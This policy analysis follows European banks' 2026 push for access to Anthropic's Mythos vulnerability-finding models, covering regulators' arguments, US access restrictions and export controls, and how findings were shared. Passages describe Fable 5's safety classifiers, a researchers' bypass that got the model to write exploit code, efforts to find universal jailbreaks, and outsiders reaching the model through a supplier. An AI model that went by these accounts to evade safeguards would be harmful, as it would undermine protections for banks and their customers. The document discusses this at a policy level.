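The case is weaker for Elderson's demand that banks search for flaws with existing AI tools. The ESRB cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the latest ones could complete every step. The test measures skill at attacking a network rather than reviewing code, and a model that completes only a third of it might still find many flaws in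 a bank's programs. But a search with the older models would probably miss some flaws that an attacker with a newer one would find, and a bank that followed Elderson's instructions fully might still not know which ones.

Banks also face limits that better tools would not remove. They must keep services running and test changes before making them. They depend on suppliers and open-source maintainers who may be slow to produce fixes, and some of their systems were built when security mattered less. For these reasons, the ESRB concluded that attackers would have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. The ECB's latest annual review had already found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*.

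The ECB's argument therefore shows that banks had a great deal of work they could do without the model and little reason to postpone it, but not that they could manage without the model for long. The ESRB did not think they could. In the warning it published alongside Buch's letter, it called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to newly developed models of this kind.

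## The view that European banks need the model itself

The ESRB's July call for access repeated a demand German officials had been making since April. Joachim Nagel (2026), president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, raised it in a speech in Rome on 21 April. Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief banking supervisor, pressed it harder in a Reuters interview later that month. Euro-area finance ministers took it up on 4 May. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España (2026), also argued for wider access in *Implicaciones para la estabilidad financiera de la disrupción tecnológica*, a section on cybersecurity in its spring stability report.

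Nagel, Theurer and the ministers all spoke before Elderson's interview of 13 May, and his remark about excuses may partly have been a reply to them. The two positions overlap a good deal. Elderson regretted that banks lacked the model, and Theurer was not telling them to wait for it. But Theurer doubted that a bank could defend itself properly with only older tools, suppliers' patches and whatever other banks chose to share, which was all Elderson could offer.

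European banks were more reserved in public than the officials who spoke up for them. Sewing thought it right to limit access for now and said the model was not "setting off any alarm bells" at Deutsche Bank. Kolja Gabriel, the German Banking Association's executive in charge of technology, expected help to come from IT security firms. He said in FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos* that these firms were already using Mythos to close vulnerabilities, and he expected a series of software updates shortly.

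### Testing a bank's own systems

Theurer's main argument was that banks without the model cannot test "which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying", as he told Reuters in remarks reported in it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. He said the banks knew they had a problem but could not analyse it.

This view assumes that a bank's systems contain flaws that nobody else will find, which is very likely for programs the bank wrote itself. Suppose a German bank approves large transfers with a program its staff wrote in the 1990s. JPMorgan Chase can run Mythos Preview on its own transfer system, repair it and tell the German bank everything it learned. Even then, neither bank will know whether the German program has a flaw of its own.

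Theurer's argument also depends on Mythos Preview finding flaws that a bank's existing tools miss. There is some evidence for this, as large US banks were rushing in the second week of May to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had flagged, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026). It is unclear how many of those an older tool would have caught. The argument is also urgent only if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws, which neither Theurer nor Elderson could be sure of.

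The software updates that Gabriel expected would meet part of the need, since they repair the products that banks buy, but they would not repair the German bank's transfer program.

A more serious objection is that wider access makes the model more likely to reach criminals. Each new organisation brings its own staff, contractors and connections, and an intruder may get in through any of them. In one small breach, members of a group on the chat platform Discord had already got into Mythos through an outside supplier's systems by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Nagel also took the danger seriously, calling the model a "double-edged sword".

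The usual answer is that hostile actors will get such a model sooner or later, so withholding it from defenders only leaves them behind. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* attributes this view to European supervisors and adds that they would not say it at a press conference. It is a good answer if attackers will get the model at about the same time whether or not Europe's banks have access. If giving the banks access means attackers get it sooner, everyone still without the model faces the attacks sooner, including hospitals and power companies that nobody was proposing to give access.

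The same article says FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned in April that immediate, broad access could itself endanger Swiss banks, because the findings might overwhelm their security teams. A bank could reduce this risk by testing its most important systems first, but attackers would still have good reason to steal a long list of its unrepaired weaknesses.

The Banco de España pointed out that nobody had fully validated Mythos Preview's abilities independently, and that Anthropic's announcement might partly be commercial positioning. (The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model by then, though not on a bank's systems.) The Banco de España still considered access necessary, reasoning that more such tools would follow even if this one proved unexceptional. That is a good reason to test banks with powerful models, but a weaker one for insisting on Anthropic's. LaCasse reported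 in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that by 11 May the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about a rival model.

### Competition between banks

Nagel made this argument in one sentence of a long speech on AI and the economy. He said Europe had to prevent misuse, but "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions". Azhar and colleagues left out the word "relevant" and reported the speech as a call for all institutions to have access. Nagel did not define "relevant", which might mean the 111 or so banks that the ECB supervises directly, or only the handful whose failure would endanger the rest.

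He did not explain how the distortion would arise either. He presumably assumed that large banks compete for the same clients across borders and that a bank with the model gains something those clients value. The Banco de España gives some support for the second assumption. It wrote that firms in Project Glasswing would have an advantage in preparing defences against attacks of this kind. Elsewhere in the text, it cites evidence that cyberattacks can lead customers to move money to institutions that seem sounder, even when they are not. If so, a US bank could profit from telling investors it had Mythos Preview, whether or not the model had made it much safer.

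However, most US banks also lacked the model, so the distortion was not simply between America and Europe. Some of these banks had the same complaint about JPMorgan. The advantage of having access would also shrink as other developers released comparable models.

Banks without the model could still compete on equal terms if US banks shared what they had found, as the ECB hoped. But a bank that sees its findings as a competitive advantage has a reason to keep them to itself. Nagel's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about relying on voluntary sharing than as proof that each bank needs access.

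It is also in tension with his wish to prevent misuse, because the fairest distribution is the one with the most users, and he did not say how to reconcile the two. Nagel further complicated his proposal by warning in the same speech that heavy reliance on a few AI providers could create operational and data protection risks, and that a disruption at one of them could affect the whole financial sector. If every large European bank searched its code with Mythos Preview, they would all depend on one American company and might all miss the same flaws.

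### Dependence on states

Theurer saw a danger beyond the banks' own security. He said "economic actors could potentially become dependent on state assistance" and that those without the technology would be in "very difficult waters".

The remark is brief, and the assistance could take several forms. A bank normally buys the security tools it needs. If a foreign company will not sell it the best one, or a foreign government blocks the sale, the bank has to ask its own government to negotiate. It might also need a public agency that has the model to test its systems, or public money after an attack it could not prevent. In each case the bank loses some control over its own defence. This assumes that the best tool stays scarce. Once several companies sell comparable models, banks can again buy what they need themselves.

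Theurer proposed that the Commission and European governments officially request access, which is itself a form of state assistance. He could reply that governments would have to secure access only once, after which banks could look after themselves. But if access depended on Washington's approval, Washington could also withdraw it. The Banco de España suggested that Europe develop strong capabilities of its own in these technologies. That might eventually reduce the dependence Theurer feared, but it would be too slow to help a bank search its systems in 2026.

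### The talks with Anthropic in May

Theurer wanted the request to go to Anthropic "or rather the United States", and said he wanted Europe to "benefit from the insights". That wording allows for something less than giving every bank the model. Over the following weeks, European officials' requests for access covered several different things.

The Eurogroup, the regular meeting of euro-area finance ministers, discussed the model in Brussels on 4 May. A senior EU official had said beforehand that governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do, and in the meeting ministers asked for more reliable information. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, told reporters that Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). He wanted Europe to consider legal instruments such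 as the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Eurogroup's president, spoke of diplomacy instead, saying that Europe did not have "the luxury of not trying to establish channels of communication with the US". The meeting ended without an agreement on access, and the ministers expected to return to the subject.

Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said that evening that the Commission was already in contact with Anthropic. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reports that the company had briefed officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, and that the Commission was assessing what they meant for EU policy and law. Dombrovskis wanted European companies to have "possibilities for this cyber resiliency testing", according to Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for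 Mythos flaws* (2026). Denuit's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* adds that the talks concerned banks in particular.

Dombrovskis asked for less than Cuerpo did. Someone else can test a bank with Mythos Preview and share the results, so the bank doesn't need to operate the model itself. This would address most of Theurer's practical argument while adding fewer users. Dombrovskis also accepted the reason for the restrictions, saying that Anthropic controlled the model so tightly because of concerns about misuse.

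The European Parliament had even less success getting answers. It arranged a hearing for 6 May with officials from the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but Anthropic said it would not attend because of the short notice. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

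The banks' own efforts had also met resistance by mid-May. Payment Expert (2026) reported on 19 May that the US government had intervened on national security grounds after weeks of discussions between Anthropic and European banks. This may not have been a new decision, since the press had reported before the Eurogroup met that the White House opposed a wider release. Payment Expert also described an arrangement with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, under which Anthropic would explain the threats to its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also runs the Bank of England. Regulators would learn more about the model without any bank finding out what the model could detect in its code.

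Cuerpo said on 22 May that the EU's talks had made only "limited progress". He now appealed to American interests, arguing that the damage such a model did to banks in Britain, Canada or Europe could spread to the United States because the financial system is interconnected. Basteiro (2026), in *Spain says EU talks with Anthropic over Mythos concerns are stalled*, reported that he also wanted the FSB and the Group of 20, the forum of the largest economies, to be involved. Cuerpo's argument was better suited to Washington than Nagel's, since the US government had little reason to worry about European banks losing business to American ones. It also had a precedent in the 2023 attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which disrupted trading in US government bonds, though the criminals had struck one of the bank's US subsidiaries.

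Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, published that day, says weeks of negotiations had brought no breakthrough. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had received "extensive information" on the risks. One person familiar with the matter expected any final decision to need US approval, and another said Anthropic was working urgently to expand access in Europe. The US government may therefore have been holding up the talks more than Anthropic was.

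On 1 June the Commission confirmed that it had held several productive meetings with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026). The meetings were about possible access for EU bodies, starting with an offer to ENISA, whereas the ministers had been asking for access on behalf of banks and companies.

### A single European test led by the ECB

Ignazio Angeloni (2026), in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, proposed a way to use the model on banks without each bank having to obtain it. He published the commentary in his own name on 5 June, through the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University in Milan. Anthropic had by then announced a wider release abroad, which Angeloni thought made checks on banks possible. He also accepted the objection that a wider release made the model more likely to fall into the wrong hands, and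 thought this made the checks more urgent.

He wanted ECB Banking Supervision to lead a one-off project with a short deadline and outside technical support, "if possible from Anthropic itself". The results would feed into the ECB's annual review of each bank, which determines how much capital it must hold. Banks would share their experience and solutions rather than use them to get ahead of competitors. Angeloni also wanted the project to use Mythos and other AI tools to build better defences, as well as to find and remove flaws.

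The plan has some clear advantages over giving each bank access. A few specialist teams could do the testing, so fewer people would need to use the model. Every bank would be tested on similar terms, which would address much of Nagel's complaint. The ECB could also compare the results and spot weaknesses that many banks shared. It had some experience from its 2024 cyber stress test, although that exercise did not search the banks' code. Supervisors did need outside help, since a study cited by it-daily found them well behind the firms they oversee in adopting AI.

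The main drawback of a one-off test is that it goes out of date. Banks change their programs constantly, and any change can introduce a new flaw. An ECB test in September would miss flaws introduced later, but a bank with its own access could run the model again after each update.

Angeloni's two uses for the results also conflict. A bank that fears a higher capital requirement has a reason to play down its weaknesses, yet the plan relies on it to discuss them openly with its competitors. The ECB would have to protect a collection of findings about the euro area's largest banks, and that collection would be an exceptionally valuable target. The project would still have needed Anthropic's consent, and probably the US government's.

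The ECB's July letter left the work with the individual banks and did not announce a common test with Mythos or any other model.

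## Why Anthropic and Washington limited access, and who was admitted later

A European bank could use Mythos Preview only if Anthropic selected it and the US government did not object. The company and the government had different reasons for caution, and neither published rules for how a bank could qualify.

### Anthropic's reasons for staged access

Anthropic gave the fullest account of its reasons in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026). It wanted to make the model's abilities available to everyone eventually, but that would take safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Such safeguards are difficult to build because attackers and defenders can make identical requests. If a bank's security engineer and a thief both ask a model to find the flaw in a payment program, a filter strict enough to stop the thief also stops the engineer.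 Until it had more precise safeguards, Anthropic controlled the risk by choosing who could use the model.

Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access, though the statement does not list them. The Discord group had already reached the model through an outside supplier, which showed why a partner's own security mattered.

Anthropic prioritised code whose failure would harm the most people. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these partners were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits that maintain code that many other organisations rely on.

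A single bank scores low on this measure. Suppose a supplier's payment software runs at 300 banks with a million customers each. The supplier protects 300 million people by repairing a flaw in it, while a bank that repairs a program it wrote for itself protects only a million. The largest banks might still qualify, because an attack on one can also hurt people who are not its customers. Anthropic did not explain how it counted.

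American banks had the model by mid-April, well before Anthropic mentioned the 100 million threshold, so that threshold does not explain their access. Their access may even have counted against European banks. Anthropic said the June group covered industries poorly represented in the first group, and gave power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as examples. It did not mention finance, perhaps because several Wall Street banks already had the model.

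Anthropic also argued that finding flaws now took less time than confirming, reporting and repairing them, which people had to do. Its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is a good reason not to admit another hundred organisations that would all search the same open-source libraries, but a weaker reason to turn away a bank that wants to search its own private code, because the bank's own staff would do the repairs.

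Anthropic did not expect the restriction to last. It thought many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic therefore agreed with Theurer that defenders needed such models, but it wanted to give the most important defenders access first. A lower-priority bank risked attackers getting a comparable model before it did.

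In the meantime, Anthropic offered outsiders Claude Security, a product that scanned code with its public models and suggested patches. Trusted security teams could also ask for the search tools Anthropic had built for its partners.

### Washington's objections

Anthropic had wanted to expand the programme sooner. In late April the White House told the company it opposed adding about 70 organisations to the 50 or so already included, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous official. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives a figure of 120 companies, which is the total the programme would have reached.

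The reported reasons for limiting access were security and computing power. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, so officials presumably feared that new users would slow the government's own work.

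Anthropic disputed this. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing further admissions with the government. The spokesperson did not deny that the government objected.

Later events mostly support Anthropic on this point. Five weeks after the objection became public, the company announced the admission of about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic was short of computing power in June, when it released a model to the general public and said it could not keep the model in ordinary subscriptions until it had more capacity. But serving 70 more companies takes much less computing power than serving millions of subscribers.

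The White House's opposition became public on 29 April, within two weeks of Anthropic's promise to British banks and similar reports about European ones. The timing helps explain why neither group got the model that spring and fits Bailey's account of the delay in Britain. So Washington was probably the main obstacle for banks Anthropic had already decided to admit, though the company's own security checks may have added to the wait.

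The reported reasons for limiting access apply to any new user, American or foreign. Different parts of the government also wanted different things. In April the Treasury Secretary encouraged American banks to test the model, and in May he promised it to Japan. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after talks about limits on the military use of its models broke down. A European bank could not tell from this whether Washington would let it use the model.

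Officials could get information more easily than banks could get access to the model. Neither of Washington's reported objections applied to briefings like those Anthropic gave the Commission and arranged for the Financial Stability Board in May, because a briefing uses almost no computing power and gives nobody else access to the model. Briefings could at least help authorities decide how urgently to warn banks.

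### The expansion of 2 June

Over the weekend of 30 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The agency would be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On Tuesday 2 June, the company announced that it was admitting about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, so the White House had evidently dropped or softened its opposition, though neither side explained why.

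Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the new members, though a spokesperson confirmed that they included government organisations. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, relayed a Financial Times list that included NATO, Samsung and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. The list also included two firms central to European finance: Swift, which runs the network banks use to send one another payment messages, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades. The Free Press Journal said France and Germany were among the countries with new members.

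Euroclear, which is based in Belgium, confirmed on 4 June that it was getting access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). The Belgian business newspaper De Tijd had reported the same about Swift.

Swift and Euroclear fit Anthropic's criterion much better than a bank does. Thousands of financial institutions depend on them, and all of those institutions become a little safer when either firm repairs a flaw in its own systems. Euro-area banks therefore benefited somewhat from the expansion without being included in it, but it did not make the programs they had written themselves any safer.

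### What Fable 5 changed for banks

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners, who could move to it from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In most cases Mythos 5 was as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better, and it cost 60% less, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

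Only a week after saying that nobody had yet built strong enough safeguards, Anthropic called its own robust enough for a general release. The two statements are easier to reconcile because the safeguards withheld most of the model's hacking skills from defenders and attackers alike, while allowing the release of its other abilities. Anthropic still had no reliable way to tell the two groups apart.

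Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous ones, such as finding security vulnerabilities.

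European officials wanted Mythos for that task. If a bank asked Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in its transfer program, the answer would come from Opus 4.8, which the bank could already use. The bank also could not have Fable 5 attack a copy of its network to see how far an intruder would get. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on attack tasks.

Fable 5 could still help a bank in other ways. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had taken one day to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The ECB wanted banks to replace outdated systems, and a tool like this could speed that up considerably. This would improve a bank's defences, but the bank would not know which of its old programs contained the worst flaws.

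The strength of the classifiers also mattered to banks, because attackers faced them too. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out such a jailbreak, and aimed to make any that emerged slow and expensive enough to catch.

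### The export controls of June

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on the evening of Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department used its national security powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been available for three days. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

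A report by Amazon researchers had alarmed the government. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic first responded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law.

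Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, on the same material. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government's later decisions are consistent with it. The company trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging work, including any that banks were doing.

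The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, and some early partners kept using it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. American banks that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it too, though none is on record as having done so.

Constantin also reports that the order cut ENISA off. The agency had received its offer of access less than two weeks earlier, and the Commission announced only in September that ENISA had access. The order therefore probably interrupted ENISA's admission before the agency had done much, if any, testing.

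The restrictions came off in stages:

- **26 June.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later as US organisations. Fable 5 remained off.
- **30 June.** The department withdrew the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the start of a "fragile truce".

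Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 on 1 July. Anthropic said it was continuing to coordinate with the government on access for the wider domestic and international group. The legal ban had ended, but Washington still influenced who was admitted. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licensing if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it released future models.

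The episode supports Theurer's worry about dependence. A euro-area bank that had moved to Mythos 5 on 9 June would have lost access three days later because of a dispute that concerned a different product and did not involve the bank. Under DORA, a bank that relied on the model for a critical function would have needed a plan for losing it. Switching to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would not have removed the risk. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the administration's request, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

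### British banks and ENISA after June

Large British banks were still waiting in mid-July, three months after Anthropic had promised them access within a week. On 14 July, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the chief executive of one of the largest had said they had no timeline. Anthropic told her it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not mention British banks.

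By then British officials were looking for ways to depend less on Washington. Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank who advised the government on AI in finance, wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Bailey called again for international coordination in a speech the same day. Rees was proposing long-term measures and Bailey was relying on American goodwill, so neither could say when Barclays or Lloyds would get the model.

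On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was more than 100 days after Anthropic's offer and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after the first partners got Mythos 5. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

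ENISA's access let an EU public body study the model directly instead of relying on Anthropic's briefings. But it fell far short of the testing of banks that Dombrovskis had asked for in May. ENISA does not supervise banks or hold their source code, and Regnier did not say that it would test any banks.

### Euro-area banks by December 2026

The most useful change for euro-area banks came in August, outside Project Glasswing, when Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos 5 and made this version available to customers on its Enterprise plans. A bank with such a plan could then use the model to search its own code and propose patches without being one of Anthropic's chosen partners. Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, mentions no restriction to American customers.

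The product limits its output because attackers are hard to tell from defenders. Users get a description of the vulnerability or a patch, and a person has to approve each fix. The model refuses requests to carry out an attack, such as stealing data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A bank could learn that its transfer program had a flaw, but could not have the model break in to show how much damage an intruder would do.

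That required fuller access, which security teams could apply for from 6 October through Anthropic's enlarged Cyber Verification Program. The program had three levels of access and covered Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models. By late November, Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2. Banks could now apply through a regular procedure, which had not existed in the spring, though Anthropic still decided whom to accept.

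| Anthropic product | Who could use it | Find flaws with a Mythos model? | Simulate attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July | No, an Opus model answers | No |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers, with Mythos 5 from August | Yes | No |
| Mythos 5 and its successors | Selected partners from June, and vetted applicants from October | Yes | Yes, depending on the level of access |

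By then, access to a Mythos model in particular also mattered less. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports two cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 model, run without safeguards, scored higher than Mythos 5.1. In one, which tested rediscovery of known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. A bank with permission to use Opus 5.5 with weaker safeguards might have had a tool about as good as the one it had been refused.

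A bank also had to accept Anthropic's data terms. By default, Anthropic stores everything that passes through a Mythos model for 30 days to check for misuse. For a bank, this could include source code and a list of flaws it had not yet fixed. Anthropic was preparing an alternative that would keep the data on the customer's own systems, but it was not ready in late November.

No commercial bank based in the euro area is publicly known to have received Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or a later Mythos model by early December 2026. The closest case is Euroclear. One of its companies, Euroclear Bank, has a banking licence, but it settles trades and holds securities for other institutions and does not compete with Deutsche Bank or ING for customers. The European subsidiaries of American banks may also have benefited through their parents.

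The silence does not prove that no euro-area bank had the model. Anthropic kept most of its partners' names private, and the June group reportedly included organisations in France and Germany. A large bank admitted that month would have had good reason to tell its investors, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did in April, so the silence suggests that the group included few or no large euro-area banks. It is much weaker evidence for the period after August, because a bank that ran Mythos 5 through Claude Security was using a feature of software it already paid for, and might not have thought that worth announcing.

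## Whether shared findings could replace access, and what US banks did

Before mid-May, US banks may not have been free to share their findings as the ECB wanted, because their agreements with Anthropic contained confidentiality terms. Anthropic relaxed these terms in the same week that Elderson advised euro-area banks to learn from banks with access to the model.

### What the agreements allowed

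Anthropic explained the terms publicly on 18 May. It said it had never had a non-disclosure agreement specifically for Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). But the agreements partners signed did include confidentiality protections, which the partners had requested at the outset because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. A bank has good reason to worry, because anyone who knows it is testing its systems with Mythos Preview can guess that it has a list of flaws it has not yet repaired.

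In the week before the announcement, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their part in the programme and share findings, best practices, tools and code at their discretion. The permitted recipients were security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. The one stated condition was responsible disclosure. Both the ECB and euro-area banks fit this list, so Anthropic's terms were no longer an obstacle when the ECB met on 26 May, eight days after the announcement, though they did not require any bank to share its findings.

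Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had also called for the change. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. For example, he said a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. Gottheimer wanted organisations to share with others they knew and trusted, after appropriate vetting. Anthropic's new terms went further by allowing them to share with the public.

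A press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), presents the change as a response to his letter. The timing makes this uncertain, because American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that he released the letter on 18 May, days after Anthropic had begun informing its partners. He may have sent it earlier, however.

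Gottheimer and Anthropic also disagreed about who had wanted secrecy. He wrote that the company had required it, while the company said its partners had asked for it. Both could be true if some partners asked and Anthropic then put the terms into every agreement. If the banks were among those that asked, Anthropic's permission would not necessarily make them more willing to talk to competitors.

### Three flaws in one payment system

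How much a US bank's report could help depends on where the flaw is. Suppose an American bank and a German bank both run their payments on Linux servers and check them for fraud with the same supplier's product, but each approves large transfers with a program its own staff wrote. On 1 June the American bank searches its whole payment system with Mythos Preview. It finds a serious flaw in Linux, another in the supplier's product and a third in its own transfer program.

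The American bank reports the Linux flaw to the maintainers, who release a patch on 1 July. Both banks can install the patch that day. During June, only the American bank knows about the flaw and can watch its servers for anyone trying to use it. It cannot warn the German bank without stretching the rules of responsible disclosure. Once the patch is out, it can advise the German bank to install it before other patches. If the advice cuts the German bank's delay from two weeks to two days, it removes 12 days of exposure. But maintainers usually say how serious a flaw is when they release a patch, so the German bank might have installed it quickly anyway.

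Mozilla's repairs to Firefox reached users in this way. American Banker reports that the version released on 21 April fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, a number Mozilla disclosed in May. A bank in Frankfurt could install that version as soon as JPMorgan Chase could. Distributing fixes this way works less well if maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. ENISA told S&P Global in May that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate". If the Linux maintainers took until September to fix the flaw, the American bank would know about it three months before the German bank did.

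A report from the American bank could help most with the flaw in the supplier's product. The American bank tells the supplier, which knows who else uses the product and can send its customers a fix. If the fix takes two months to write, the American bank could, with the supplier's agreement, tell the German bank how to protect itself in the meantime. Blocking outside connections to the product might be enough, and the German bank could do this without knowing the details of the flaw. Gottheimer's hospital example is similar.

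About one in five cyber incidents affecting euro-area banks originated with outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A warning about a flaw would help in fewer cases than this, because malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents.

The American bank will also test only the products it uses. If the German bank buys its fraud checks from a company with no American customers, no US bank is likely to examine them. And if a supplier has its own access to Mythos, its European customers can get warnings directly from the supplier instead of from a US bank, as ING and UBS hoped to do in the spring. Palo Alto Networks, one of the launch partners, published an advisory on 13 May that covered 26 vulnerabilities in its products. It normally disclosed fewer than five a month.

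No other bank runs the American bank's transfer program, so once the flaw is repaired, the American bank can safely tell the German bank about it. The program might, for example, have let one employee approve a transfer twice when two people were supposed to approve it. The German bank can check its own program for the same mistake, but as Theurer's argument implied, it still needs to have its code examined for other mistakes.

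Shared findings can partly replace access for software that banks have in common, but they are a poor substitute when a bank wrote the code itself.

### Lessons about sorting and fixing

A bank with the model also learns how to handle many findings at once. It has to decide which are real, which to fix first and how to test the fixes without stopping payments. Describing these methods doesn't reveal any particular flaw, so the bank can share them with other banks immediately. This would have been the easiest way to meet the ECB's request for lessons from testing.

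Bank of America's experience gives an idea of how much work is involved. In October its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, disclosed that the bank had brought in about 1,000 outside contractors during the second quarter to help fix vulnerabilities that Mythos and other AI models had found. They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*) and worked through patches and other fixes (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*).

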